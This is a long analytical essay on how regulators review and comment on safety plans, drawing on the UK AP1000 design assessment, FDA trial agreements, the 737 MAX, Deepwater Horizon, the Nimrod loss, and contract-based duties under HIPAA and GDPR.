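A regulator that suggests a layout in March will find it awkward to refuse that layout in November. Its staff would have to admit that they missed something, and the company would reasonably complain that it had spent money following their advice. US courts rarely hold an agency to informal advice from its staff, so the pressure to approve is mostly practical, though it can still be strong.

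A reviewer who spends two years improving a design alongside its engineers may also come to see it as they do, even if nobody offers a job or a favour. This is a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The engineers, meanwhile, may answer each comment but stop looking for hazards that the reviewer did not mention.

Commenting on drafts takes scarce staff away from inspecting working plants, and some of the drafts never become final plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the UK government set up to review nuclear regulation, listed the availability of qualified people among the problems that keep the sector from delivering on time and on budget.

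Commenting on drafts also exposes the regulator to blame. After a fire, the company will point to the letter in which the regulator raised no objection. The FAA tries to prevent this by telling airports that they remain responsible for their plans, but such a disclaimer probably protects the regulator better in court than in press coverage.

### Fifty-one issues in one reactor design

Britain's voluntary Generic Design Assessment (GDA) lets a company submit a reactor design before anyone has a licence to build it at a particular site. ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) gives a timetable of about 12 months to agree the scope, 12 to assess the fundamentals and 24 to examine the details. A company that completes all three steps successfully receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation.

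Inspectors number their written comments and set dates for the replies. ONR's *Selected Spent Fuel Interim Storage Technology ALARP Demonstration* (2020), the fiftieth formal observation on the UK HPR1000 reactor design, gave the company three weeks to acknowledge the comment and just over five to agree a plan for resolving it. A "regulatory issue" is more serious, and ONR defines it as a shortfall that could prevent acceptance. A "GDA issue" is a significant but resolvable problem that remains at the end of the generic design assessment (GDA). The company must resolve it before ONR will consider permitting safety-related construction.

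Westinghouse, an American company, entered its AP1000 reactor for GDA in 2007. According to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017), its first safety report, submitted in December 2008, was not a coherent safety case and relied too heavily on material based on the American application. Westinghouse made only editorial corrections in April 2009. The December 2009 version had the same weakness, but ONR finished its assessment by asking more questions. In December 2011 ONR gave the design an interim acceptance with 51 GDA issues attached.

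Westinghouse paused the process that year and resumed it in 2014. It then rewrote the 28-chapter safety report, sending drafts to ONR and revising them after comments. Some technical chapters went through four or five drafts. ONR accepted the design in March 2017, ten years after the start. By then the regulators had spent 29,000 working days on it, or about 130 years' work for one inspector at 220 days a year. They had assessed 3,300 documents and asked 2,003 questions.

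Two technical problems are the best evidence that this effort was useful. After some faults, the AP1000 removes heat through a tank of water inside the containment building. The water boils, condenses and drains back into the tank. ONR doubted Westinghouse's assumption about how much water would fail to return. The concern applied to every AP1000, and Westinghouse responded with physical tests, new analysis and changes to the plant. ONR also found evidence that the demonstration for the reactor's major vessels might not comply with the American design code, and alerted the other regulators.

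Companies were already building AP1000s in China and the United States when the regulators dealt with these problems. In Britain, nobody had yet received a site licence for one, so the problems could be corrected on paper. This supports the argument about cost, although ONR does not give the cost of fixing either problem on paper or during construction.

Evidence about independence is harder to interpret. During the final phase, ONR and Westinghouse held around 1,020 meetings, more than one per working day. ONR formally closed the first of the 51 issues on 14 October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017, and the chief inspector confirmed the acceptance three days later. ONR also concluded that Westinghouse had addressed its comments on the 2010 draft only "to a certain extent".

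The closures were bound to bunch near the end because ONR would not formally close an issue until it had approved the final assessment report. Their timing is therefore weak evidence that ONR was hurrying to finish. ONR also left 708 findings from the whole assessment for a future licence holder to resolve, mostly because the answers depended on the site, the operator or later design work. The number of findings suggests that ONR had not stopped criticizing.

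The first four designs to complete a full GDA all won acceptance. The comments may have improved weak designs until they were good enough, or ONR may have found it hard to refuse companies after years of joint work. The acceptance record can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is even less informative because other designs dropped out early.

ONR recovered its costs from Westinghouse, including about £11.5 million for its own staff in the final phase. That protects taxpayers, but it doesn't recover the inspectors' time. In 2018 Toshiba wound up the company that planned to build three AP1000s at Moorside, in north-west England. Nobody has built one in Britain, so there is no British operating record to test the 29,000 days of work against.

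### The trial design that the FDA stopped accepting

ONR warns companies that acceptance of a design does not guarantee later permission to build it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a firmer promise. Through its Special Protocol Assessment, a company can ask the FDA to agree in writing that the design of a planned drug trial could support approval. A trial protocol describes how the company will prove its claims, so it resembles an aircraft certification plan more than a plan for controlling hazards.

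Under the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a company normally meets FDA staff, then submits a complete protocol with specific questions before the trial begins. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. It concentrates on what determines whether the trial could prove anything, such as who may enter, the dose, the outcome measured and the statistical analysis. If the company sends unsolicited revisions during the review, the FDA ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn, and a revised protocol starts a new 45-day period. This seems a good way to stop companies from using reviewers to help write their protocols.

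The FDA's letter records both agreement and disagreement. A company can still run the trial without agreement, and the FDA will judge the results when the company applies for approval.

If they do agree, federal law lets the FDA change the agreement after testing begins only with the company's written consent, or if the director of the reviewing division identifies a "substantial scientific issue" that is essential to determining the drug's safety or effectiveness. The director must offer the company a meeting about the issue. If the company makes substantive changes to the trial without the FDA's consent, the FDA is no longer bound by the agreement.

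From the programme's start in 1997 through 2016, the FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements and rescinded less than 1% of them. The FDA attributes the low rate to careful reviews, but it could also reflect its reluctance to break a written promise, as critics of early comment would predict.

One of the few rescissions involved Amarin, which made a purified fish-oil drug called Vascepa. The FDA had agreed to the design of Amarin's ANCHOR trial, which measured triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients taking statins. Amarin announced in 2011 that the trial had met its main goal.

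In October 2013, the FDA rescinded the agreement. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that the agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to show that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk in patients with levels below 500 mg/dL. FDAnews' *FDA Pulls Amarin’s SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA* (2013) called the decision a surprise, although it followed a disappointing advisory committee vote. Citeline's *RESCINDED* reported that Amarin's shares fell 16% in after-hours trading.

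Amarin appealed. In a statement reposted by BioPharmaWatch, the company argued that the committee would have favoured approval if the FDA had asked it about the use covered by the agreement. In January 2014, the reviewing division refused to reinstate the agreement, and the shares fell a further 24%, according to BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014). BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA* reported that the division thought Amarin's information supported testing whether Vascepa reduced major cardiovascular events, which Amarin still had to prove.

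In 2018 Amarin reported that a larger trial had found about 25% fewer cardiovascular events among patients taking Vascepa, and the FDA approved the drug for reducing that risk in 2019. The result supported the drug more than it supported the original agreement. In 2022 researchers reported that another drug, pemafibrate, had lowered triglycerides without reducing cardiovascular events, so the FDA had good reason to doubt triglycerides as a measure of benefit.

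The Amarin case shows that a regulator can reject what it helped to shape. The FDA reversed itself after Amarin had carried out the agreed trial and reported success. But Congress had explicitly allowed the agency to do so, and Amarin bore most of the cost of the reversal.

### The software change that Boeing did not explain

A regulator can comment only on what it knows about. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA approved it in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

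Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds and allowed it to move the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, about four times as far in one activation. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key FAA certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change.

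Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found earlier omissions. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

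Delegation made the omissions more dangerous. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing employees authorized to act on the agency's behalf. Some of these employees knew about the simulator result and did not report it. In 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorized staff. It also found that Boeing had scattered its information about MCAS across so many documents and groups that FAA staff had trouble seeing its significance.

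Much of the FAA's early work therefore concerned a version of the software that Boeing later replaced. More comments on that version would not have helped. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including relevant design changes, and added civil penalties for knowing violations. It also told the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating findings on critical design features.

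The House investigators also found cases closer to what critics of early comment fear. FAA specialists had identified problems with how the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris and with lightning protection on the 787, but FAA managers sided with Boeing both times. The inquiries do not establish how often this happened, or how many defects similar discussions prevented in other aircraft, because investigators were looking for the causes of two crashes.

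### Rules that protect the regulator's judgement

The three schemes handled the main choices differently:

| | UK reactor assessment | FDA trial agreement | 737 MAX certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the comments | Numbered questions, observations and issues, with many meetings | A letter recording agreement and disagreement | Comments on certification plans, issue papers and meetings |
| What outsiders see during the review | Safety documents, formal issues and progress reports | Very little | Very little |
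| Who makes the final decision | ONR's chief inspector, after review by a panel and a board | The FDA division's director, for most protocols | The FAA, relying on many findings by Boeing staff |
| Deadline for comments | Varies with the submission | 45 days, with notice of any delay | No general deadline |
| Effect of agreement | ONR may still refuse permission to build | The FDA must keep to it unless a legal exception applies | Boeing must still prove that the design complies |

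Written comments make it easier to establish later who raised a concern and what the company promised. Informal talks are quicker, and people may be more candid in them. ONR (2025) recommends "sandboxes", in which companies propose unusual ideas and regulators question them outside any formal decision. It ran one with the Environment Agency in 2023 on two possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry. The danger of informal talks is that the company will remember the inspector's encouragement but not the caveats. In early engagement on reactors, the regulators deal with this by keeping a written record of each meeting.

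Publication gives people outside the relationship between the regulator and the company a chance to object. ONR published the AP1000's issues and Westinghouse's plans for resolving them. For the newer Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor, anyone can send the company a comment, and the regulators use relevant comments and replies in their assessment, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor design completes second step of regulatory assessment*. *Effective Regulator Dutyholder Relationships* (2024), a set of Hazards Forum workshop slides, presents giving citizens' associations a role as a defence against capture and corruption. Braithwaite proposed something similar in 1982.

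The FDA generally keeps advisory committee discussions of trial protocols closed to protect trade secrets. Some nuclear security information must stay secret too. Publication would also have done little about MCAS unless Boeing had first described the change in a publishable document.

An agency can separate the people who advise from the people who approve. Separating them completely takes two sets of specialists, and even one set can be hard to recruit. ONR used a less demanding method for the AP1000. Each inspector had to present the case for closing an issue to a panel, which could challenge it, and a separate assurance function oversaw the panel's decision on the whole design. Outside consultants could inform a decision but not make one. But everyone on the panel works for the same agency and may feel the same pressure to finish.

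Some of that pressure comes from government. ONR's *A guide to enabling regulation* (2020) describes the agency's independence in decision making as "absolute". Yet the regulators may consider whether a project fits government policy when choosing which companies get early advice beyond the first day. This is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors' time, but it becomes a problem if inspectors start to feel that a favoured project must succeed.

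The government now also wants faster assessments. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) announced changes aimed at assessing a design in two years. The target excludes initial preparation, according to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, and companies must submit more complete documents before the assessment starts. That condition is sensible given Westinghouse's early drafts. Even so, two years is ambitious. ONR once expected the Rolls-Royce design to take 53 months in all, and later extended the plan to 57 months, ending in December 2026.

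Deadlines are easier to meet for small pieces of work. In a preliminary design review, the regulators aim to comment on each document within four weeks. The company replies within two weeks, and the two sides meet two weeks later to discuss unresolved issues. If the FDA needs outside advice on a protocol, it should tell the company within the original 45 days why its response will be late and when to expect it.

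Deemed approval, which treats a regulator's silence as consent, is a poor rule for drafts. When Westinghouse submitted a consolidated draft in December 2010, most ONR inspectors were too busy finishing their assessments to comment on it. Under deemed approval, Westinghouse could have claimed approval for a report that needed years of further work. The rule for late decisions on train control plans, which requires the regulator to explain the delay and set a new date, would suit drafts better.

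How far a comment should bind either side depends partly on when the company gets it. Before ONR grants a site licence, its advice on a design is voluntary, and some companies now apply for a licence without any GDA. After granting the licence, ONR can impose hold points, which legally prevent the company from starting a stage of work until ONR agrees. At the end of an earlier GDA, ONR tried to specify these in advance. It set 17 for resolving its findings, but the licence holder's construction schedule had only four. ONR has since left licence holders to discuss the timing with it.

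Companies would usually prefer the regulator to be bound, and they worry about how easily it can withdraw from an agreement. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* pointed out that the FDA can rescind an agreement even after a trial meets its goals. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2016) asked the agency to explain more fully what counts as a "substantial scientific issue" and to be more consistent within and between its divisions.

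The FDA takes little risk in binding itself, because it agrees only to the main features of one trial and remains free to find the drug unsafe or the results unconvincing. A regulator that bound itself to a whole safety plan would need a much wider exception, since an unforeseen hazard could appear in any part of the work.

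## Do approved plans prevent accidents?

Laws that require factories to plan have probably reduced toxic pollution in the United States. The evidence that approved plans prevent rare disasters is much weaker. A National Academies committee that studied pipeline and offshore oil rules in four countries concluded in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that claims about different types of regulation are too often anecdotal. It found little systematic research on which types work, and under what conditions.

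### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risks from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants covered by these laws with changes at other plants. She examined how many pounds of chemicals each plant released, how many chemicals it reported, and what it did to prevent pollution.

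The comparison plants matter because pollution was falling anyway. Manufacturers' reported toxic releases fell by 37% nationally between 1988 and 1993, so in a simple before-and-after study, part of that decline would have looked like an effect of the planning laws.

Bennear found that plants subject to the laws reduced their releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash report a finding from her related work that covered plants reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. That figure is difficult to interpret because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, and a few very large plants can dominate an average.

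The effect may also fade. The National Academies cite Bennear's article and two other works as evidence that firms' behaviour is hard to sustain, because planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some of them. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a duty to plan is enough only while firms keep finding improvements that pay for themselves. A firm may run out of such improvements in the first few years.

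Bennear's results are therefore good evidence for the duty to write a plan, at least in the early years, but they do not show whether approval or flow-down adds anything. They also concern pollution, which a factory emits continuously and reports every year, whereas an explosion may happen once in a plant's lifetime or not at all.

### Advice, fees and customers' demands

States also tried milder programmes that offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, or charged filing fees and penalized plants for failing to report. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated that these programmes cut a plant's average annual releases by 11% to 15%.

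None of these measures requires anyone to write a plan, which complicates the case for planning laws. If a state introduces free advice along with a planning law, a researcher can easily attribute the effect of the advice to the law. Bui and Kapon also found that plants learned from others in the same industry in different states, so some of the comparison plants were probably improving because of programmes that did not cover them. A study that ignores this will underestimate the programmes' effect.

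They also found that plants responded to fees and reporting penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This is discouraging for safety plans because many of the duties in them, such as thinking carefully about what might go wrong, are very hard to monitor.

The closest thing to statistical evidence on flow-down is a survey by Richard Andrews and colleagues, which Coglianese and Nash describe. It covered 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because a customer required it. Managers at those factories reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at factories with neither a system nor a customer requiring one. The two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. This is mildly encouraging, but the managers were rating their own factories, and those who had worked to install a system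 will be inclined to think it works.

Coglianese and Nash also describe a voluntary programme that the Environmental Protection Agency set up with metal finishers in 1998. About 300 firms joined and showed large improvements since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston found that many of those improvements had happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash conclude from four such studies that the effect of management-based strategies ranges from clearly positive to nonexistent. They recommend using these strategies, but not as the main way to protect the environment.

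### Plans that exist only on paper

Some people in the offshore industry call it "pencil-whipping" when a company documents its safety system at length but doesn't follow it. Firms can also avoid the duty to plan. The National Academies cite research on small chemical firms that moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold for the rules. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the planning rule increased the risk.

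A regulator can catch this only by checking the work as well as the document. Coglianese and Lazer conclude in *Management-Based Regulation* that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what counts as good management. An inspector can see in a minute whether a valve is in place, but needs far more time and training to judge whether a company has analysed its risks properly.

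Few regulators have enough people for this. According to the National Academies, America's offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they often visited several in a day with a checklist. The British and Norwegian regulators had relatively large staffs and fewer than 500 facilities between them. British inspectors spent days on a platform, talking to workers and watching what they did. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that auditing one operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

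Approving plans in advance adds to the regulator's workload because companies are waiting for an answer. The US pipeline regulator avoids this problem by reviewing plans only after companies have started using them. That seems better than approving plans without reading them properly, as happened in the Gulf of Mexico.

### The spill plan that listed walruses

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP off Louisiana. The explosion killed eleven workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil escaped from the well for 87 days.

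In 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the offshore regulator, approved BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the animals a spill might harm, none of which live there. It also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that BP had copied about half of the wildlife appendix from government websites, apparently without checking whether the material applied to the Gulf. The commission saw little sign that MMS had reviewed the plan critically.

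Four other large oil companies had spill plans about as careless as BP's. In June 2010 members of Congress compared the five plans and found them nearly identical. Four of the five, including BP's, mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. MMS had approved all five plans.

The mention of walruses was embarrassing but fairly harmless. A more serious flaw was BP's claim that its equipment could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, several times the rate at which the well leaked. During the spill, skimming boats recovered only about 3% of the oil. A reviewer might have found the problem in time by asking how BP had arrived at its figure and whether the equipment could recover that much in open water.

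This plan contained mistakes that MMS did not catch before approving it. The plan covered what BP would do after a spill, so the mistakes did not cause the explosion, but they are evidence that MMS did not read the plan carefully.

### The gap between BP and Transocean

The causes of the explosion had more to do with flow-down. BP designed the well and decided how to drill it, while Transocean's crew ran the rig, and each company had its own safety system. They linked the two systems with a "bridging document", meant to establish whose procedures apply to which task. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the document covered only six matters of personal safety, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. It did not mention loss of well control, the most dangerous thing that could happen on the rig.

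On the evening of the explosion, BP and Transocean staff misread a pressure test meant to show whether cement had sealed the well. The presidential commission found that neither MMS's rules nor the companies' own procedures explained how to carry out or interpret this test. Four days before the explosion, MMS had approved BP's procedure for temporarily closing the well, on the same day BP requested approval. That procedure did not say what test result would count as a failure, so the approval could not have helped much, and an inspector on the rig that night would have had no written standard to enforce.

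The rig had gone seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day's work, and managers from both companies were on board that day partly to congratulate the crew. The National Academies warn that reducing everyday injuries offshore may have little discernible effect on the risk of explosions and fires. A bridging document about falls addresses an everyday kind of injury, one common enough for a company to count.

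According to Oceana (2011), a conservation group, the commission blamed BP, Transocean, Halliburton (which had cemented the well) and the government's regulators. The commission also recommended a larger budget and more staff for the regulator. Two companies could still sign a document nearly as thin under the contractor rules the government has since introduced.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment with a very hot air duct. The danger had existed for years, because the air force had added one of the ducts around 1979 and the refuelling equipment in the 1980s.

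The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case that should have identified this hazard. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, wrote most of the safety case between 2002 and 2005. A ministry team managed the work and accepted the result, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

The Nimrod Review, by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), found failures by all three. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not disclose this at the meetings where the ministry's team accepted its work. QinetiQ supported acceptance without having read BAE's reports. The ministry's team then handled the remaining hazards badly. The safety case treated a fuel leak in the compartment as improbable, although the fleet had a long record of leaks.

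Haddon-Cave thought the main reason was that almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. This is a particular danger with old equipment, since a good record makes a careful search for hazards seem pointless.

The document contained an error about leaks, and the approval process did not catch it. Nobody properly checked the document against the aircraft's maintenance history, which might have been enough to expose the error. The problem also lay in how the ministry used its contractor, though not in flow-down. It had passed the job of thinking about the hazards to the contractor, and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had too little part in it. The FAA guards against something similar with its rule that an airport may not leave its safety plan to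 the construction contractor.

Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have found the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, although critics of safety cases often cite the accident. That conclusion is easier to reach after an investigation has identified the duct, but the leaks and the duct could both have been found before the accident. He recommended shorter safety cases, written mainly by the organization that operates the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

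The two disasters also show the limits of learning from failures. Investigators read safety plans closely after people have died, but they hold no such inquiry into platforms that did not explode. It is therefore hard to know how many equally poor plans did no harm, or how many good ones prevented an accident. The inquiries into the 737 MAX have the same limitation.

### Why the effect on accidents is hard to measure

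Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and a new approval rule halves the rate. Treat disasters as independent events, so that the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of a decade without a disaster is then

$$e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

under the old rule and

$$e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%$$

under the new one. A quiet decade is only weak evidence that the rule works, and a disaster in its first year is weak evidence that it doesn't. Even if statisticians knew the old rate exactly, they would need about 200 years of records for a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. No industry stays the same for that long.

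Researchers can instead study smaller accidents, which are numerous enough for statistical analysis. Coglianese and Nash mention Paul Kleindorfer's analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical plants. He found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from the local community all influenced accident rates. But the two federal planning rules for chemical plants, from 1992 and 1996, applied nationwide, so there is no comparison as convenient as Bennear's between states with and without a planning law.

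Norway's offshore regulator combines data on events such as gas leaks, fires and losses of well control into one indicator of the risk of a major accident. According to the National Academies, the indicator suggests that this risk has fallen by about half. This is some of the more hopeful evidence for having regulators examine plans before work begins. But the result depends on how the regulator weights each type of event, and companies might have become safer anyway as their equipment improved. The result also holds only if fewer small leaks mean fewer large explosions, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

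Rules tend to change together, especially after a disaster. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government introduced the safety management rule, tightened its requirements for wells and broke up MMS. Oil companies also made their own changes, partly because they had seen what the spill cost BP. If offshore drilling became safer afterwards, it would be very hard to tell how much any one of these changes contributed.

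Pollution researchers have the same difficulty. By weight, about half of the toxic releases US factories reported were chemicals already regulated under the Clean Air Act. Bui and Kapon found that the government's database did not mark these chemicals reliably. In one group of 17 that the Act covered, it marked only two. Researchers who relied on the markings could have credited a planning programme with reductions that the Act had required.

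Many firms also had safety systems before any law required them. A multinational drilling company may have written safety cases for Britain for years before the United States required something similar. The American rule then helps only to the extent that it changes what the company does, and it may not change anything. Voluntary plans are also hard to evaluate because companies whose managers care about safety are more likely to write them, and those companies would probably have fewer accidents even without a plan.

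Most of the data comes from the firms. Factories often estimate their toxic releases instead of measuring them, and the government checks few of the figures. A new rule can change what firms report without changing what they do. The Brandeis University working paper *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* concludes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Offshore near-miss reports are even harder to interpret, because a company that starts taking safety seriously will probably report more near misses and could look more dangerous than a competitor that reports none.

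America's offshore regulator has tried to reduce this problem with a confidential system for reporting near misses, run by a separate statistics agency. Confidentiality should make people more willing to report, but the system is voluntary, so a change in the number of reports may still reflect a change in who takes part. A better test would be to introduce approval in some districts before others and have government inspectors count the hazards they find in each. That would not require relying on companies' reports or waiting for a disaster.

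## What can bind a company with no government customer?

A private company that sells nothing to government, takes no public money and needs no licence has little reason to sign a contract with a regulator to follow an approved safety plan. Even if the company is willing, an agency with nothing to offer might not get a binding contract, because US courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives something in exchange.

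Another difficulty is privity, the rule that generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The people a safety plan protects, such as a plant's neighbours, are not parties to it. Courts sometimes let outsiders sue as third-party beneficiaries, meaning people to whom the parties intended to give an enforceable right. If the agency does not enforce the contract, such a suit may be the only way to do so.

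### The clinics that could not sue

US law caps the prices that drug makers may charge certain hospitals and clinics, mostly ones that treat poor patients. Each drug maker accepts the caps by signing a standard contract with the Department of Health and Human Services. The companies sign because Medicaid will not otherwise cover their drugs, and Medicaid is a much larger market. It spent $31 billion on prescription drugs in 2004, while the hospitals and clinics under the caps spent about $3.4 billion in 2003.

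Santa Clara County, California, which ran several of the clinics, sued Astra and eight other drug companies for overcharging. The statute gave clinics no right to sue, so the county relied on the contract, which named the clinics as recipients of the discount. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), in an opinion by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The contract had no negotiable terms and only repeated the statute, so a suit to enforce the contract was in effect a suit to enforce the statute.

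Ginsburg also thought that thousands of clinics suing separately would produce conflicting rulings on a price formula that HHS had to apply uniformly. Congress had barred HHS from disclosing the price data a clinic would need to tell whether a company had overcharged it.

The county's best argument was that HHS enforced the caps badly. HHS's inspector general had estimated that clinics overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. Ginsburg replied that Congress had responded to such reports in 2010 by strengthening HHS's powers, not by letting clinics sue. That is a fair reading of what Congress did, but it doesn't help a clinic if HHS still fails to act.

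In a footnote, the court left open whether an agency can write a contract that expressly lets outsiders sue. A safety agreement that merely repeats a statute would therefore probably give a plant's neighbours no claim, but they might have one if the agreement added duties and named who could enforce them. English law is clearer, because since 1999 an outsider has been able to enforce a contract term if the contract expressly allows it.

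### Clauses that a statute requires

A statute can require two private companies to sign a contract before they work together. For example, rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally forbid a hospital to give patients' records to an outside billing company, which the rules call a business associate, until that company has signed a contract containing certain terms.

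HHS lists ten of these terms. Among them, the billing company must protect the records, report any improper disclosure to the hospital, and make its books available to HHS. The hospital must be able to end the contract over a serious violation. The billing company must also ensure that any subcontractor with access to the records accepts the same restrictions, and that subcontractor must do the same in its own contracts. The restrictions therefore flow down in full from one private company to the next. HHS offers sample wording but does not require it, and the parties can agree to stricter terms, such as a shorter deadline for reporting improper disclosures.

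A hospital might prefer to ignore violations by a cheap and convenient supplier. Under the rule reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital that knows of a pattern of serious violations is itself in violation unless it takes reasonable steps to stop them and, if those fail, ends the contract where feasible. But because this duty applies only when the hospital knows of the pattern, the rule gives it little reason to look for violations.

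HHS can also penalize the business associate directly. MMG Fusion, a Maryland company, makes software that health-care organizations use to communicate with patients. In December 2020 an intruder got into its systems and obtained names, addresses, birth dates and appointment times, some of which later appeared on the dark web. HHS learned of this from a complaint and opened an investigation in March 2023. It found that MMG had potentially violated the rules by disclosing information about some 15 million people, failing to analyse its security risks properly, and failing to notify its customers.

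MMG settled for $10,000 and three years of monitoring, according to HHS (2026). The payment is less than a tenth of a cent per person affected. HHS took the company's finances into account, which is reasonable, but fines will not deter a company that is too poor to pay a meaningful one. The monitoring may matter more. MMG must send HHS its revised policies for review and approval, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*.

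The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extends the same technique to most personal data. Under Article 28, a company that has another firm process data on its behalf must bind that firm by contract or a similar legal act. If the firm hires a subcontractor, it must impose the same data protection duties on the subcontractor, and the firm remains fully liable to its customer for the subcontractor's failures.

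In an opinion posted by the Romanian regulator, dataprotection.ro, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded that the customer need not systematically ask for the subcontracts in this chain. The customer should decide case by case whether it needs to see them to show that it has complied. This is practical for a company with hundreds of suppliers, but a missing clause several levels down could go unnoticed until the data leaks.

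### Rules that a company writes and a regulator approves

Neither HIPAA nor Article 28 generally requires a regulator to read anything in advance. Article 47 of the GDPR requires a regulator to approve a company's "binding corporate rules", which are a corporate group's own rules for protecting personal data that it sends abroad. Groups have a reason to write them because Article 44 forbids transfers out of the EU unless they meet certain conditions, and approved rules are one way to meet those conditions. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the transfer rules for sending European users' data to the United States without adequate protection.

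Suppose a hotel group based in Amsterdam wants to send guests' records to its call centre in Manila. EDPB's *Co-Operation procedure for the approval of Binding Corporate Rules* (2025) sets out the process:

1. The group proposes a lead regulator, here probably the Dutch one. The other national regulators have two weeks to object, or up to four if one of them asks for more time.
2. The Dutch regulator comments on the draft and the group revises it. If the regulator is not satisfied, it sends new comments and another round begins.
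3. One or two other regulators examine the revised draft. They normally have a month to respond, and there may be several more rounds.
4. The group produces a consolidated draft, and all the national regulators have up to a month to comment on it.
5. The EDPB gives an opinion on the final draft. The Dutch regulator then approves the rules, after any amendments the EDPB asks for. If it refuses to follow the opinion, the EDPB can take a binding decision.

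The law firm Arthur Cox points out that steps 2 and 3 can be repeated any number of times. If the regulators disagree, they can meet privately to settle what to ask of the group. This should keep the group from receiving contradictory comments, which is a risk when nearly 30 regulators can read the same draft.

A regulator that misses its deadline counts as agreeing with the draft. This differs from deemed approval because the lead regulator must still read the rules and issue a decision. It seems a good compromise when many agencies have a right to comment, since one slow agency cannot hold up the rest.

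Once approved, the rules must bind every member of the group and can support transfers from any EU country without further authorization. A group member in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside it. The rules must also give enforceable rights to the people whose data the group holds, according to the European Commission's *What are binding corporate rules?*. A hotel guest can therefore enforce the rules, unlike the clinics in *Astra*, which could not enforce the contracts in that case. Article 47, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires suitable training for staff who regularly handle personal data.

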